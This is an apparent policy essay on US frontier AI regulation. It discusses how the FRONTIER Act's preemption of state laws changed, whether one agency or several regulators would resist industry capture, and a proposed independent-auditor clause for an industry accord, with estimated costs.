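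The FRONTIER Act shows that public criticism can also change a bill's text. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the act grew in seven weeks out of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because of its sweeping override of state laws. The July bill had a narrower override, which the Foundation for American Innovation says covered new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. By December, the revised bill no longer overrode stronger state laws. Its original Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, was no longer formally a sponsor, so the change may have made the bill better but less likely to pass.

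### One expert agency or several regulators

One disadvantage of placing the regulator in the Commerce Department is that the department also promotes American business. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft would have let the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director. A developer with influence over one cabinet member might then influence the whole system. The Atomic Energy Commission posed a similar problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974.

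An independent agency could hire specialists for long careers, gather incident reports in one place and concentrate on safety. The main objection is that the industry would have only one body to capture. Ball opposes a central regulator partly on political economy grounds, and the Civil Aeronautics Board is a good example of how such a regulator can be captured.

Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of persuading any one regulator to be lenient. If it must satisfy three independent regulators, it has only a 2.7% chance of persuading all of them. But if it can choose the most lenient of the three, it has about a 66% chance of persuading at least one. Having several regulators therefore protects the public only when a company must satisfy all of them. Congress could create an expert agency and still leave states free to enforce stricter laws, which would concentrate expertise without giving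 developers a single regulator to capture. Developers would have to file duplicate paperwork, but regulators could reduce this by accepting the same forms.

### Redrafting the Accord's audit clause

The Accord asks an outside auditor whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A revised clause could read:

An independent administrator will assign each company an auditor and pay it from a common pool. Only the administrator may dismiss the auditor. The auditor will apply criteria published before the audit and list every frontier model it did not examine. It may publish its conclusions without the company's consent, after allowing ten days for corrections and security redactions. It will report serious dangers to CAISI immediately, and the company will not sue it for reporting in good faith. A second auditor will repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the tests.

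Each signatory could agree to these terms in a contract with the administrator, which would make the promise enforceable without a new law. A company could still reject an auditor that had a conflict of interest or failed a security check, as long as it published the reason.

The costs below are based on an assumed audit fee of $1.5m, half of it for testing, and an assumed administrator's budget of $600,000, shared among six companies.

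| Change | Why the auditor needs it | Extra annual cost to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment and payment through a pool | The company can't punish a bad report by hiring someone else | $100,000 |
| Published criteria and a list of omissions | The company can't redefine success or hide a model | About $100,000 in staff time |
| Freedom to publish and report | A confidentiality agreement can't keep a failure secret | No direct fee, but a bad report may delay a release |
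| Repeated tests | A careless or false pass is likely to come to light | $150,000 |

The extra $350,000 would raise the cost of the audit by about 23%, but a two-week delay to a new model that would earn $60m a month could cost nearly $30m. A developer that resists the revised clause is therefore unlikely to be worried mainly about the fees. It may fear the delay, or have a legitimate concern about letting an unfamiliar auditor see its secrets.

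The companies have agreed to hire their first auditors by 31 December, which leaves too little time to set up a pool of auditors. Those contracts could still guarantee the auditor's freedom to publish and require the company to announce any dismissal and let the auditor respond. American public companies must already disclose a change of financial auditor within four business days, including any recent disagreements with the auditor. A similar term would place almost no burden on an AI developer unless it wanted to dismiss its auditor without public notice.
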